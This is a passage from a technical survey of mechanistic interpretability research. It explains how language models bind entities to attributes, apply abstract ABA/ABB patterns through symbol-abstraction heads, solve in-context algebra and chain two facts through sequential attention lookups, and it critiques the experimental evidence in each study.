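In an ordinary prompt, all three give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts in which they disagree:

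| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They ran the second prompt, took the vector at its last token from just before the model retrieved the answer, and patched it into the original prompt. If the vector carries "second group", the answer becomes "jam". If it carries "Ann", the answer becomes "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original prompt. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer becomes "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

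The model needs the reflexive mechanism to answer questions like "Who loves pie?" A lexical search for "pie" would only work if the position of "Ann" held the word "pie" as an address, and the causal mask prevents this because "Ann" comes first. Instead, the model copies a pointer to "Ann" forward to "pie" in the same clause. When "pie" appears again in the question, the model retrieves this pointer from the earlier "pie" and passes it to the last token, where it serves as the query that finds "Ann".

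Gur-Arieh and colleagues found evidence for this route by blocking attention in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. When the answer came first in its group, stopping the word in the question from attending, in layers 8 to 12, to its earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came last, accuracy stayed at 90% even if the word in the question couldn't attend to any of the listed items in any layer. A lexical search doesn't need this attention, because the word in the question already contains what the model has to search for.

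Gur-Arieh and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation for the patch that produced "pie", which is that the vector already contained the answer. In their test, Ann loves cod in the second prompt, but the word "cod" is missing from the original prompt. A vector that contains the answer should make the model say "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would have no match in the original prompt. The model didn't say "cod". It did when they patched the vector one layer later, after retrieval had begun, so the model was able to give an answer that was absent from the prompt.

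The multiple-choice exception, direct binding, may be an early observation of the reflexive mechanism. Both prompts in that experiment contained both letters, so a pointer to a letter would have reversed the answers just as the letter itself would.

### Twenty groups

The main experiments used lists of 20 groups, most of them with three members, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument. The positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer in the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of the outputs in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position, as if the model had only approximate information about position.

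The other two mechanisms gave sharper signals. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its group, the lexical mechanism when it came last, and both contributed when it was in the middle. These results describe what happens when the signals conflict. The signals normally agree, so the results don't mean that the model usually ignores position in the middle of a list. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues aligned the positional signal with one of the other two, the model consistently chose the answer that both signals indicated.

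The pattern appeared in all nine models tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the tasks, and two of the models did all ten.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote a formula that predicts the score of the answer from each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P,\sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

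The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, which are 2, 1 and 3 in the example with ale and jam. The lexical and reflexive terms each add a fixed amount to one group. The positional term is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ centred on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ is larger in the middle of the list. With a width of 0.5, a neighbouring group gets 14% of the peak, but with a width of 3 it gets 95%, so position alone barely distinguishes the two groups.

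They fitted the weights to the outputs of Gemma 2 2B on the music task, using 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices. The formula's probability distribution had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. The abstract reports this as 95% agreement, but it isn't the share of answers the formula predicts correctly. Predicting only the group at the patched position scored 0.44, worse than giving all 20 groups the same probability (0.50).

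Removing one term at a time shows what each contributes:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer last in group |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.92 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the model's outputs for each combination before fitting the formula, so it describes the model's typical behaviour, not its answer to a particular prompt. The formula also leaves out some interactions between signals. For instance, the lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed near the positional one and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive one.

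They then put unrelated sentences between the groups. Moderate amounts of filler changed the mixture little. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal was weaker, and the positional signal had nearly vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text.

### A grid for several relations

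In all of these lists, an entity has one attribute of each kind, but ordinary text often gives an entity several of the same kind. Suppose Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. An index for Jose leads to both Austin and Berlin, so the model also needs to identify which relation the question is about.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that models give each attribute two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. The attributes then fill the cells of a grid:

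| | Relation 1: origin | Relation 2: residence |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

To find the grid, Dai and colleagues generated short texts in five subject areas and labelled every attribute with its two indices, such as [2, 2] for Berlin. They took the vectors at the attributes from layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and applied partial least squares, a regression method that finds the few directions most closely related to the labels. They used random labels as a control. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. On the two strongest directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities ordered along one and relations along the other. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

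To test whether the model also uses these indices, Dai and colleagues moved the vector $h$ of an attribute across the grid:

$$h^* = h + \alpha W^\top(p - Wh)$$

The matrix $W$ turns a vector into grid coordinates, $p$ is the target point, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The researchers moved the attribute vectors to 10,000 such points and recorded the attribute's logit at each one. The logit for "Berlin" should be highest while its vector stays in Berlin's own cell and fall as it moves away, and they found this pattern across their samples. In a control experiment, disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions hardly changed it.

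If the prompt says that Jose "is now living in Berlin" and the question ends with "Jose is now living in", an induction head can answer by matching the phrase and copying the next word. Dai and colleagues therefore used one-shot queries, which give one solved example and don't name the relation, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The phrase "Jose to" doesn't appear earlier in the prompt, so an induction head can't match it. The model has to work out from Perm that the question is about residence and then apply this to Jose.

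They suggest that the model takes the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose", then combines them at the last token to search for the cell [2, 2]. Steering results are consistent with this. Shifting the relation index by one at the example's attribute lowered the original answer's logit and raised the logit of the attribute in the next relation. Shifting the entity index at the name, or either index at the last token, had the corresponding effects.

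When Dai and colleagues changed the order of the attributes for the second and third entities, the relation indices still followed the order in which the text had first introduced the relations, so the index isn't just an attribute's place in its sentence. A grid fitted to the reordered texts predicted the original indices well ($R^2$ around 0.8, where 1 is perfect), and the reverse also held. Relations with similar meanings, such as "hates being" and "dislikes being", had similar coordinates, so the index isn't a pure number either. One-shot queries rule out copying after a repeated phrase, but the model might still be matching partly on what a relation means.

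It is less clear whether all subject areas share a grid. A grid fitted to one area often predicted the indices in another poorly, and shifting the vectors between the two areas improved the fit. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a common structure in different locations. However, their formula computes the shift for a given pair of indices. If each cell gets its own shift, the two grids will line up even when their shapes differ.

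### Which accounts agree

Ordering IDs refine binding IDs by specifying that the tag records an entity's place in the order. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position doesn't matter, because their experiments changed where a vector appeared to be after the model had computed it. If "first person" is already part of the vector at "Alice", it stays there when the vector's apparent position changes. The positional mechanism also depends on the order of the groups, not on a count of tokens.

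Lookbacks explain how ordering IDs lead to an answer. The grid adds a second index for the relation. The address in Prakash and colleagues' stories already had two indices, one for the character and one for the object, but the grid's second index is new because the question may not name the relation at all.

The two accounts conflict over whether an index is enough for binding. Feng and Steinhardt claim that binding depends only on a vector's own word and its ID, but the lexical mechanism requires an attribute to also store the name of its entity. Both sets of results can be right for the prompts they used. With two or three groups, every group is at or near an end of the list, where the positional mechanism is strong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of groups from 3 to 20 and found that the positional mechanism had less influence on the middle groups as the list grew. The experiment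 with seven boxes may show the start of this decline, since equal steps along the ordering direction sometimes repeated or skipped an object.

The cell-based account hasn't been tested this way. Dai and colleagues used several relations but few entities, and they acknowledge that models may use other mechanisms alongside the grid. A list of 20 people with four attributes each would show whether the entity index also becomes less precise for people in the middle of the list.

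All of these mechanisms are forms of match-and-copy, with different keys:

| Operation | What query and key match on | What attention copies |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | the current token | the token that followed it |
| First lookback in the story | ordering IDs of character and object | ordering ID of the drink |
| Second lookback in the story | ordering ID of the drink | the drink |
| Lexical retrieval | the name in the question | the answer |
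| Reflexive retrieval | a pointer to the answer | the answer |
| Retrieval from the grid | entity index and relation index | the attribute |

Prakash and colleagues point out that an induction circuit needs only one copy, because the repeated token itself supplies the query, while in a lookback the model copies the reference to both the token that attends and the token it attends to. The query at the last token can therefore match "first drink" even though that token is only a colon. A lookback thus uses query composition as well as key composition.

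An index works as a key for any words, including names the model has never seen together, but the model must be able to tell neighbouring indices apart. A name is a more exact key, but it works only if the question repeats the name and the answer comes after the name. Chained variable assignments, such as "a = 5, b = a", are harder because looking up "b" returns "a", which the model must then look up too.

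## How does a model apply an abstract pattern to new symbols?

A model can apply an abstract pattern by identifying each symbol's role in the examples and then putting a new symbol in the same role. After "cat dog cat" and "red blue red", "sun moon" should continue with "sun", because the third item repeats the first. Literal induction doesn't help, since "moon" hasn't appeared before.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B applies abstract patterns to new symbols. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, all following the same rule, either ABA (the last item repeats the first) or ABB (the last item repeats the second). The items were random tokens, so the model couldn't rely on associations between particular words. It completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

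### Three types of heads

Take a prompt with the examples "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe". (A separator follows each item in the actual prompts.) The rule is ABA and the answer is "ks". Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds it in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the items within each example. At the second "iac", they attend to the first "iac" and copy its place in the example, but not the token itself. This marks the third item as an A.
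2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the third item of each example. They bring back the mark A, which predicts that the next item will also be an A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads search the unfinished example for the item marked A and copy "ks".

The first stage separates what attention matches from what it copies. If $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $s_j$ a vector that depends only on the place of item $j$ in its example, a symbol abstraction head would ideally output

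$$o_i=\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(q(x_i)\cdot k(x_j)\big)\,s_j$$

The tokens affect only the attention weights, so any two ABA examples give the same output at their third items.

The third stage requires "ks" to carry the mark A, although no symbol in the unfinished example has repeated yet. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds the mark to the vector at "ks", much like a binding ID. In both rules, A is the first item and B is the second, so the mark may be little more than an ordering ID.

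### The same token in different roles

To find out whether a head carries a role or a token, Yang and colleagues built prompts in which the two come apart:

| | Original | Role changed | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac | iac ilege iac |
| Example 2 | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest | ptest yi ptest |
| Unfinished | ks ixe | ixe ks | ixe ks |
| Rule | ABA | ABB | ABA |
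| Answer | ks | ks | ixe |
| Role of the answer | A | B | A |

The first two prompts have the same answer, "ks", but in the second it plays role B. Suppose we replace a vector in the original prompt with its counterpart from the second. If the vector carries the role, the model should now answer "ixe", the B in "ks ixe". If it carries the token "ks", the answer should stay the same. If the vector comes from the third prompt instead, it should change the answer to "ixe" only if it carries the token.

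Each patch is scored by how much it raises the logit of "ixe" relative to that of "ks". Patches from the second prompt had an effect at the third items of the examples in early layers, and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. Patches from the third prompt had an effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. This order matches the three stages. When Yang and colleagues patched one head at a time, only a small share of heads had a clear effect.

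The attention patterns of the ten highest-scoring heads of each type also fit this account. At the third item, for instance, the symbol abstraction heads attended to the first item in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples.

Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs across prompts. If a head represents roles, its outputs for two different tokens in the same role should be more alike than its outputs for the same token in different roles. This was mostly true of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, but their outputs also reflected which tokens the prompt used. The retrieval heads' outputs mainly reflected tokens, as expected. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the variables as approximate, and suggest that this may be why a language model's reasoning sometimes depends on a problem's content as well as its form.

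Ablating heads of any of the three types, starting with the highest-scoring, quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. As a control, low-scoring heads were removed from the same layers, and the probability reached zero only when almost all heads were gone. Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads are necessary and sufficient, using "sufficient" to mean that patching the heads changes the answer in the predicted way. They don't report the stricter test of replacing everything outside the circuit.

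### Related heads and other models

Symbolic induction heads are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across the heads of Llama3-70B, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the ordinary induction score, but 0.82 with the function-vector score. Yang and colleagues suggest that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. This makes sense because "the third item is an A" is a compact description of the task.

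Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, found individual heads that copied random sequences literally and also matched more abstract patterns. The two findings can both be right, because those heads matched tokens that were similar in some way, whereas "ixe" and "yi" share only their place in the pattern.

In a longer version of the study, Yang and colleagues tested 13 models and added analogies between strings of letters and between words. They found the three stages in the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families, but the GPT-2 models had low accuracy and rarely formed symbol abstraction heads. Models may also use different heads for the same stages in different tasks, rather than one set for all abstract patterns.

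### A rotation instead of two stages

Li and Webb's *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* examines how such mechanisms develop in training. They trained transformers from scratch with the same design as GPT-2 small. Each five-token input contained one complete example and an unfinished second one.

Three heads in the first layer became symbol abstraction heads, with the same attention pattern and response to patching as those in large models. The failure of the pretrained GPT-2 models therefore can't be due to their design alone. Even smaller models may be enough, since *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that two layers can learn an abstract template.

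But the models trained by Li and Webb didn't develop symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the final position stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of its vector, one for A and one for B. Later layers then rotated these parts depending on the rule. As a simplified picture, let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be numbers that stand for the two tokens, and suppose the output layer reads only the second slot:

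$$\text{ABB: } (x_A,x_B)\to(x_A,x_B), \qquad \text{ABA: } (x_A,x_B)\to(-x_B,x_A)$$

Without a rotation, the model outputs the B token. A quarter-turn rotation moves the A token into the second slot, so the model outputs A instead.

Li and Webb checked this with linear probes. The unfinished example always used the same two tokens, in either order, and they trained the probes on ABA prompts to detect whether a particular one of them was the answer. Since the answer in ABA is always the A token, a probe could succeed by tracking either the token's role or whether it was the answer. They could tell which by testing the probes on ABB prompts, where the answer is the B token. Probes on the first five layers always tracked the role, and those from the eighth layer on always tracked the answer, with the switch happening in the sixth and seventh layers. These results and the plots of the model's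 vectors are consistent with a rotation, but Li and Webb don't report an experiment that blocks or reverses it.

They suggest the other two types of heads may need more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they haven't tested this.

### Diverse training data

To measure how far a model relies on an abstract role, Li and Webb changed the vector $z$ at the third token of the example. For an ABA prompt, they applied

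$$z \leftarrow z - \bar z_{ABA} + \bar z_{ABB}$$

in every layer, where each $\bar z$ is the average vector at that position over many prompts with the rule. For ABB prompts they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer that the other rule requires. The averages come from other prompts, so the intervention works only if the model represents the rule in much the same way whatever the tokens are.

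The flip rate rose with every type of diversity they tried:

| Training data | Less diverse | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Vocabulary size | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules (100 tokens) | 5% with 2 rules | 95% with 10 rules |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are |

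The last row concerns role bias. If "iac" only ever plays role A in training, the model can identify the rule as ABA by seeing "iac" in third place, without comparing it with the first item. Models trained on fully biased data were almost always right on similar prompts. But those with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time. Models with a larger vocabulary passed this test at every level of bias, perhaps because learning a separate association for each of thousands of tokens is harder.

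Two of the comparisons are less clear than they look in the table. Models trained on 200 examples didn't learn the task at all, so their low flip rate is weak evidence of which solution they tended toward. The ten rules were also longer patterns, such as ABABA, so that comparison changed both the number of rules and their length.

The flip rate also depends on when it is measured. Li and Webb usually measured it when accuracy first reached 95%, but with small vocabularies it rose sharply if training continued well beyond that point. The model had evidently learned one solution first and replaced it later. A much smaller model with two layers took longer to learn the task with 50 tokens, but its flip rate was already 96% by the time it had learned the task. Li and Webb suggest that this model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

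### Networks without attention

The flip rate was also high in models without features that seem useful for handling symbols. It was 100% in a transformer that used the same matrix for queries, keys and values, and about 90% in one that replaced dot products with a small learned network. It also reached 100% in all five training runs of a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and received all the tokens at once as one long vector. The perceptron needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

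The same held for a binding task with inputs like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Swapping the binding IDs changed the answer every time in both kinds of network. Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms are caused mainly by the diversity of the data, not by the architecture.

Alternatively, the flip rate may be an easy test. With two rules, the network only has to store one bit indicating which rule applies, in a form that doesn't depend on the tokens. Any network that computes and uses this bit will pass, however it does so. The network without attention has no heads, so a high flip rate can't be evidence for the three-stage circuit. Li and Webb acknowledge that they don't know how this network does the task. It also reads a fixed number of positions, each with its own weights, whereas attention applies the same operation wherever an item appears.

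### A transformer built by hand

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote a symbolic program and compiled it into the weights of a modified transformer, so they know what every connection does.

In their main task, an example turns "B C V D E" into "D E V B C", and the network must do the same to "F G V J K L". The answer is "J K L V F G". This is harder than ABA because a variable can stand for a string of any length. The network first has to work out that V is a fixed marker between two slots, since V also appears in the new input while the strings around it change. It then writes the answer as follows:

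1. It checks which slot came first in the example's output. This was the second slot, which held "D E".
2. It looks up the second slot in the new input and writes its first symbol, J.
3. It continues the same string with K and L, as an induction head would.
4. At the end of the string, it checks what came next in the example's output, which was V and then the first slot. It therefore writes V, F and G.

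The first and last steps resemble symbolic induction because they match slots rather than symbols. The second step resembles retrieval. Attention in this network picks exactly one position, and the network has no MLP layers because it moves symbols without changing them.

Smolensky and colleagues also prove that programs in their language can compute anything a computer can. They stress that their work concerns what a transformer can compute, not what it learns in training. The models trained by Li and Webb illustrate this difference, since they learned to use a rotation for a much simpler task.

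### Algebra with meaningless symbols

Filling in a pattern mostly involves copying the right item. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave small transformers a task in which copying is often impossible. Each prompt lists facts such as "kp=d", meaning that k combined with p gives d, and ends with an unfinished fact. The facts come from finite groups, which are sets whose elements combine according to certain laws, as hours on a clock do under addition. The letters get new meanings in every sequence, so the model can't learn in training what k stands for.

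The smallest group in the training data has three elements. If d, k and p stand for 0, 1 and 2 on a clock with three hours, the full table is:

| First \ second | d | k | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | d | k | p |
| **k** | k | p | d |
| **p** | p | d | k |

Todd and colleagues considered five ways to complete a fact from others in the prompt:

- Verbatim copying: for "kp=", find an earlier "kp=d" and copy d.
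- Commutative copying: for "kp=", find "pk=d" and copy d. This works only in groups where the order doesn't matter.
- Identity recognition: "dp=p" shows that d leaves other elements unchanged, so "dk=" must be k.
- Cancellation: each element appears only once in every row and column. For "kk=", the fact "kd=k" rules out k and "kp=d" rules out d, which leaves p.
- Association: "pp=k" means that kk equals k(pp), which is the same as (kp)p. Since "kp=d" and "dp=p", the answer is p.

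They then built test prompts that contained the facts needed for one of these methods but excluded simpler shortcuts such as copying. With 50 facts in the prompt, a four-layer model scored between 97% and 100% on the first four methods and 60% on association. It was also nearly perfect on eight-element groups it hadn't seen in training.

A single head in the last layer does most of the copying. Patching its output into a prompt where copying was impossible raised the probability of the target by 0.91 on average, while patching any other head raised it by at most 0.08. The head attends to the answer of the repeated fact or, if no fact is repeated, to the reversed fact. It copies from the reversed fact even in groups where order matters, so the answer may be wrong.

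The identity rule combines two heads. One raises the scores of both letters in the question, so for "dk=" it promotes d and k. The copying head, in a second role, attends to earlier facts that involve the identity and lowers the score of d, the identity, which leaves k as the answer. Todd and colleagues reproduced this behaviour on other questions. Steering the model's vectors towards those for identity questions made it favour both letters about equally, and adding a false fact that presented one letter as the identity then made it prefer the other.

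For cancellation, the model raises the scores of all letters in the same group as those in the question and lowers the scores of letters already ruled out. Todd and colleagues trained a method to find a 16-dimensional subspace of the last attention layer's output that carries the letters in the group. When they patched this subspace from one prompt into another, the model gave the answer implied by the first prompt's group and the second prompt's exclusions in 99.8% of cases. They found a similar subspace for the exclusions. Because they selected these subspaces for producing the predicted answers, the results show that the information is present in a usable form, but they are weaker evidence of how the model computes it.

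On prompts where neither form of copying was possible, identity recognition could solve 29% of the questions, cancellation another 39% and association another 17%, averaged over different numbers of facts. The model solved 87%. Todd and colleagues calculate that these mechanisms leave 2.6 percentage points unexplained, but the gap is probably larger, because the model often fails on questions that need association.

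### Are these mechanisms symbolic?

Yang and colleagues say that symbol processing requires two properties, invariance and indirection. Invariance means that a variable has the same representation whatever its value, and indirection means that a variable points to content stored elsewhere. They argue that their circuit has both properties, and that it is evidence against both the view that language models only imitate the statistics of their training data and the opposing view that neural networks need built-in machinery for symbols.

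The evidence for invariance is good but not perfect, because the heads' outputs still contain some information about the specific tokens. The evidence for indirection comes from the retrieval heads, which turn a role into a token. The flip rate tests only invariance, so current evidence can show at most that the networks without attention meet that criterion.

A looser definition of symbolic processing would include much simpler circuits. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), even the record that a previous-token head writes for an ordinary induction head works rather like a variable in a classical program. If that counts as symbolic processing, it occurs even in two-layer transformers, and finding it in a large model is not surprising.

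Smolensky and colleagues set a higher standard, which includes parts that can themselves have parts, values that move as a whole, and results built from the results for each part. The ABA task tests little of this because every variable holds a single token and the patterns have no inner structure. Success on it doesn't show that a model could handle a pattern in which A is itself a pattern.

Todd and colleagues call their mechanisms symbolic for a different reason. Transformers that learn arithmetic with fixed symbols often store numbers as points on circles, which a model can't do when the symbols change meaning in every prompt. Todd and colleagues also argue that identity recognition and cancellation go beyond copying, because the model has to infer relations from several facts. But their models are weakest at association, the one method that uses the result of one fact as an input to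 another. Adding layers didn't reliably help. Accuracy on association ranged from 52% to 86% in models with 2 to 10 layers, and the 8-layer model did worst.

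## How does a model chain two facts stated in the prompt?

A model can chain two facts by looking up the first and using the result to look up the second. An example is the prompt "Ann is the mother of Beth. Beth is the mother of Cleo. Therefore, Ann is the grandmother of". Neither fact mentions both Ann and Cleo, so the model has to connect them through Beth. Each step in the chain is called a hop, and the item the two facts share, here Beth, is called the bridge entity. Association in the algebra task needed the same kind of step.

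The model could answer correctly without following the link. Cleo is the only person in the prompt who is never called a mother, so the model could find her by elimination. A better test adds other chains as distractors, such as a second family with its own grandmother.

### Five chains and a query

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on such a test. Each input has five chains of the form A → B, B → C, where A is the source, B the bridge and C the end. The input contains only the entities, not the arrows. The last token repeats one of the five sources, and the model must return the end of that chain.

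The entities come from a vocabulary of 30 and change roles in every sequence, so the model can't memorise which ones belong together. The chains appear in random order and can interleave, but A → B always comes before B → C. Guo and colleagues call the first entity in each pair the parent and the second the child. A bridge is the child in one pair and the parent in a later one, while an end is only a child.

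The model has three layers with one attention head each. It also has MLP layers, but skipping them barely changed its accuracy, so the explanation covers only the three heads. Training lasted 10,000 steps, with 512 new sequences at each step.

### First, a guess among the ends

In roughly the first 400 steps, the model learned to give all five ends about the same probability, which makes it right about 20% of the time. To do this, it has to tell ends from bridges, since both occur as children. Guo and colleagues describe how:

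1. In the second layer, each child attends equally to all the parents before it and copies them.
2. In the third layer, the query attends equally to all the children. The vector it copies from each child raises that child's own score and lowers the scores of the parents before it.

Take two chains in the order A B D E B C E F, followed by the query A. If every increase and decrease counts as one point, the scores are:

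| Token | A | D | B | E | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times raised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Times lowered | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bridges B and E gain a point as children but lose it as parents. The ends C and F are never parents, so nothing lowers their scores and they tie for first place. The actual amounts differ because attention divides its weight among the tokens it reads.

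Guo and colleagues checked this by applying the logit lens to the value vectors of the ends. At step 400, an end's value vector gave that end a logit of 7.14 and the bridges before it −1.55. Bridges after it had a logit near zero (−0.02), so the model suppresses bridges based on their place in the current sequence rather than memorising which tokens to suppress. By step 2,000, the first two figures were 11.50 and −4.80, so the suppression kept growing after the model had learned to answer correctly by other means.

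Guo and colleagues describe the first layer at this stage inconsistently. In the main text, they say that it already copies each parent to its child, but in the appendix they describe its attention at step 400 as uniform. The guess doesn't need this copy, because parents and children alternate and the model can tell them apart by position.

### Then, two searches in a row

At around step 800, the model's accuracy rose abruptly, and soon it was almost always right. The attention patterns at the end of training show a different procedure, which Guo and colleagues call the sequential query mechanism. For the same example, it works like this:

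| Layer | What attends where | What it copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each child attends to its parent | The parent | The first B holds a record of A, E of D, C of B, and F of E |
| 2 | The query A attends to the child with a record of A | B | The final position now holds A and B |
| 3 | The final position searches with B and attends to the child with a record of B | C | The model outputs C |

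The first two layers form an induction circuit, in which the second layer uses A to retrieve the bridge, B. The third layer then searches the same records with B. This is query composition, as in the two lookbacks in Prakash and colleagues' stories. If the third layer searched with A instead, it would only find B again.

The distractors don't interfere because their records don't match. In layer 2, E holds a record of D, which doesn't match A, and in layer 3, F holds a record of E, which doesn't match B.

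An ordinary previous-token head would cause an error here, though. In A B D E B C E F, the first B comes just before D, although the two belong to different chains. If D recorded its predecessor, the third layer would match B to both D and C. The trained first layer avoids this error because only children attend to their parents. It can identify the children by position because every pair has exactly two tokens. In ordinary prose, the distance between two linked names varies, so a language model needs some other way to tell which names a sentence connects.

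The model could also have joined the two facts before reaching the query, by storing A at C's position, but Guo and colleagues found that it learned sequential querying instead. Their evidence is mainly attention patterns and logit-lens readouts, and includes no patching experiments on the heads. The lack of patching matters less than it would in a large model, because this model has only one head per layer and few other routes for the information.

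### What the three-parameter model tests

Guo and colleagues wanted to show that the two mechanisms cause the two phases of training. They had two hypotheses. The guessing mechanism produces the slow improvement at the start, and the sequential query mechanism produces the sudden jump. To test them, they built a model that can only do sequential querying and has just three trainable numbers:

- $\alpha$ controls how strongly children attend to their parents.
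- $\beta$ controls the search for the bridge.
- $\gamma$ controls the search for the end.

The first two do the same jobs as in Muşat and colleagues' description of a single induction head, but $\gamma$ now controls a second search. Let $S(u,M)=e^u/(e^u+M)$ be the attention weight of an item that scores $u$ when $M$ others score zero. The three attention weights are then

$$w_1=S(\alpha,N), \qquad w_2=S(\beta w_1,2N), \qquad w_3=S(\gamma w_1w_2,2N)$$

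and the loss is $-\log S(\xi w_3,V)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\xi$ is fixed at 30.

Little happens at first because each search depends on the steps before it. A weak record of the parent therefore makes both searches weak. When $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all zero and the sequence length $N$ is 23, $w_1$ is about 0.04 and $w_2$ is about 0.02. Raising $\gamma$ by 1 then raises the score in the last search by less than 0.001. As $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow, the same increase in $\gamma$ has a much larger effect.

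As expected without the guessing mechanism, the simulation showed no gradual early improvement. The loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps but still dropped suddenly after that, while all three numbers rose together. Guo and colleagues conclude that this validates both hypotheses.

The result shows that learning two dependent searches is enough to produce a sudden drop in loss. It is weaker evidence about what causes the drop in the transformer, because sequential querying was the only way this model could reduce its loss. The timing of the drops also isn't comparable, since the two models used different training algorithms and learning rates. Blocking one of the mechanisms in the transformer during training would test the cause more directly.

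### Pretrained models with distractors

Guo and colleagues then tested whether pretrained language models have the same difficulty with distractors. They wrote six templates about families, places, languages, species and time zones. In the species template, a species belongs to a genus and the genus to a family, and the prompt ends just before the family's name. They chose the names at random and invented those for places and species so that the models couldn't rely on facts learned in training.

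With one chain in the prompt, Llama 2-7B usually predicted the correct end. Adding a second chain cut the probability of the correct end by about half in all the templates. With up to five chains, the correct end had about the same probability as any particular wrong one, much as in the small model at step 400.

Guo and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B. With one distracting chain, all three gave results similar to Llama 2's. With more distractors, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 gave the right answer a higher probability, and OLMo gave it a lower one. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models are close to the jump that the small model made at step 800. This comparison is only an analogy, because these are different models, not stages in one model's training.

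Brief fine-tuning removed the problem in Llama 2. Guo and colleagues trained it on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant chain and one distractor, for 1,000 steps of four prompts each. Afterwards the model gave the right answer a high probability even on prompts with five chains. Guo and colleagues had predicted this, because in sequential querying an additional chain only adds records that don't match.

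### Does Llama use the same circuit?

These results show that Llama 2 behaves like the small model, both when it guesses and when it succeeds. Guo and colleagues call this similarity strong evidence that it uses the same mechanisms, but they didn't examine its attention heads. They argue that a large model's circuit for this task would involve too many heads to interpret easily.

Other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. The species prompt ends with "classified under the family", and the text describes only the end entities as families. A model could use the word "family" to narrow its choice to the end entities, without cancelling out any bridges. The templates about mothers and fathers give no such hint, but a model might guess in different ways on different templates.

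The success with five chains makes a shortcut that works only for two chains unlikely, but it doesn't identify the circuit. Any method that follows the links correctly would succeed, including one that joins the facts before the query. Guo and colleagues also expected the improvement in Llama to be abrupt, but they report only its performance before and after fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether it was.

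Activation patching could provide more direct evidence. Suppose Ann's daughter is Beth in one prompt and Dora in another, and both prompts list Beth's and Dora's daughters, with different names in each. Researchers could run the model on the second prompt, copy the last token's vector at a middle layer, and patch it into the run on the first prompt. If the model then named Dora's daughter from the first prompt, the vector must have carried the bridge, Dora, and later layers must have used it to search the first prompt.

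### Later tests

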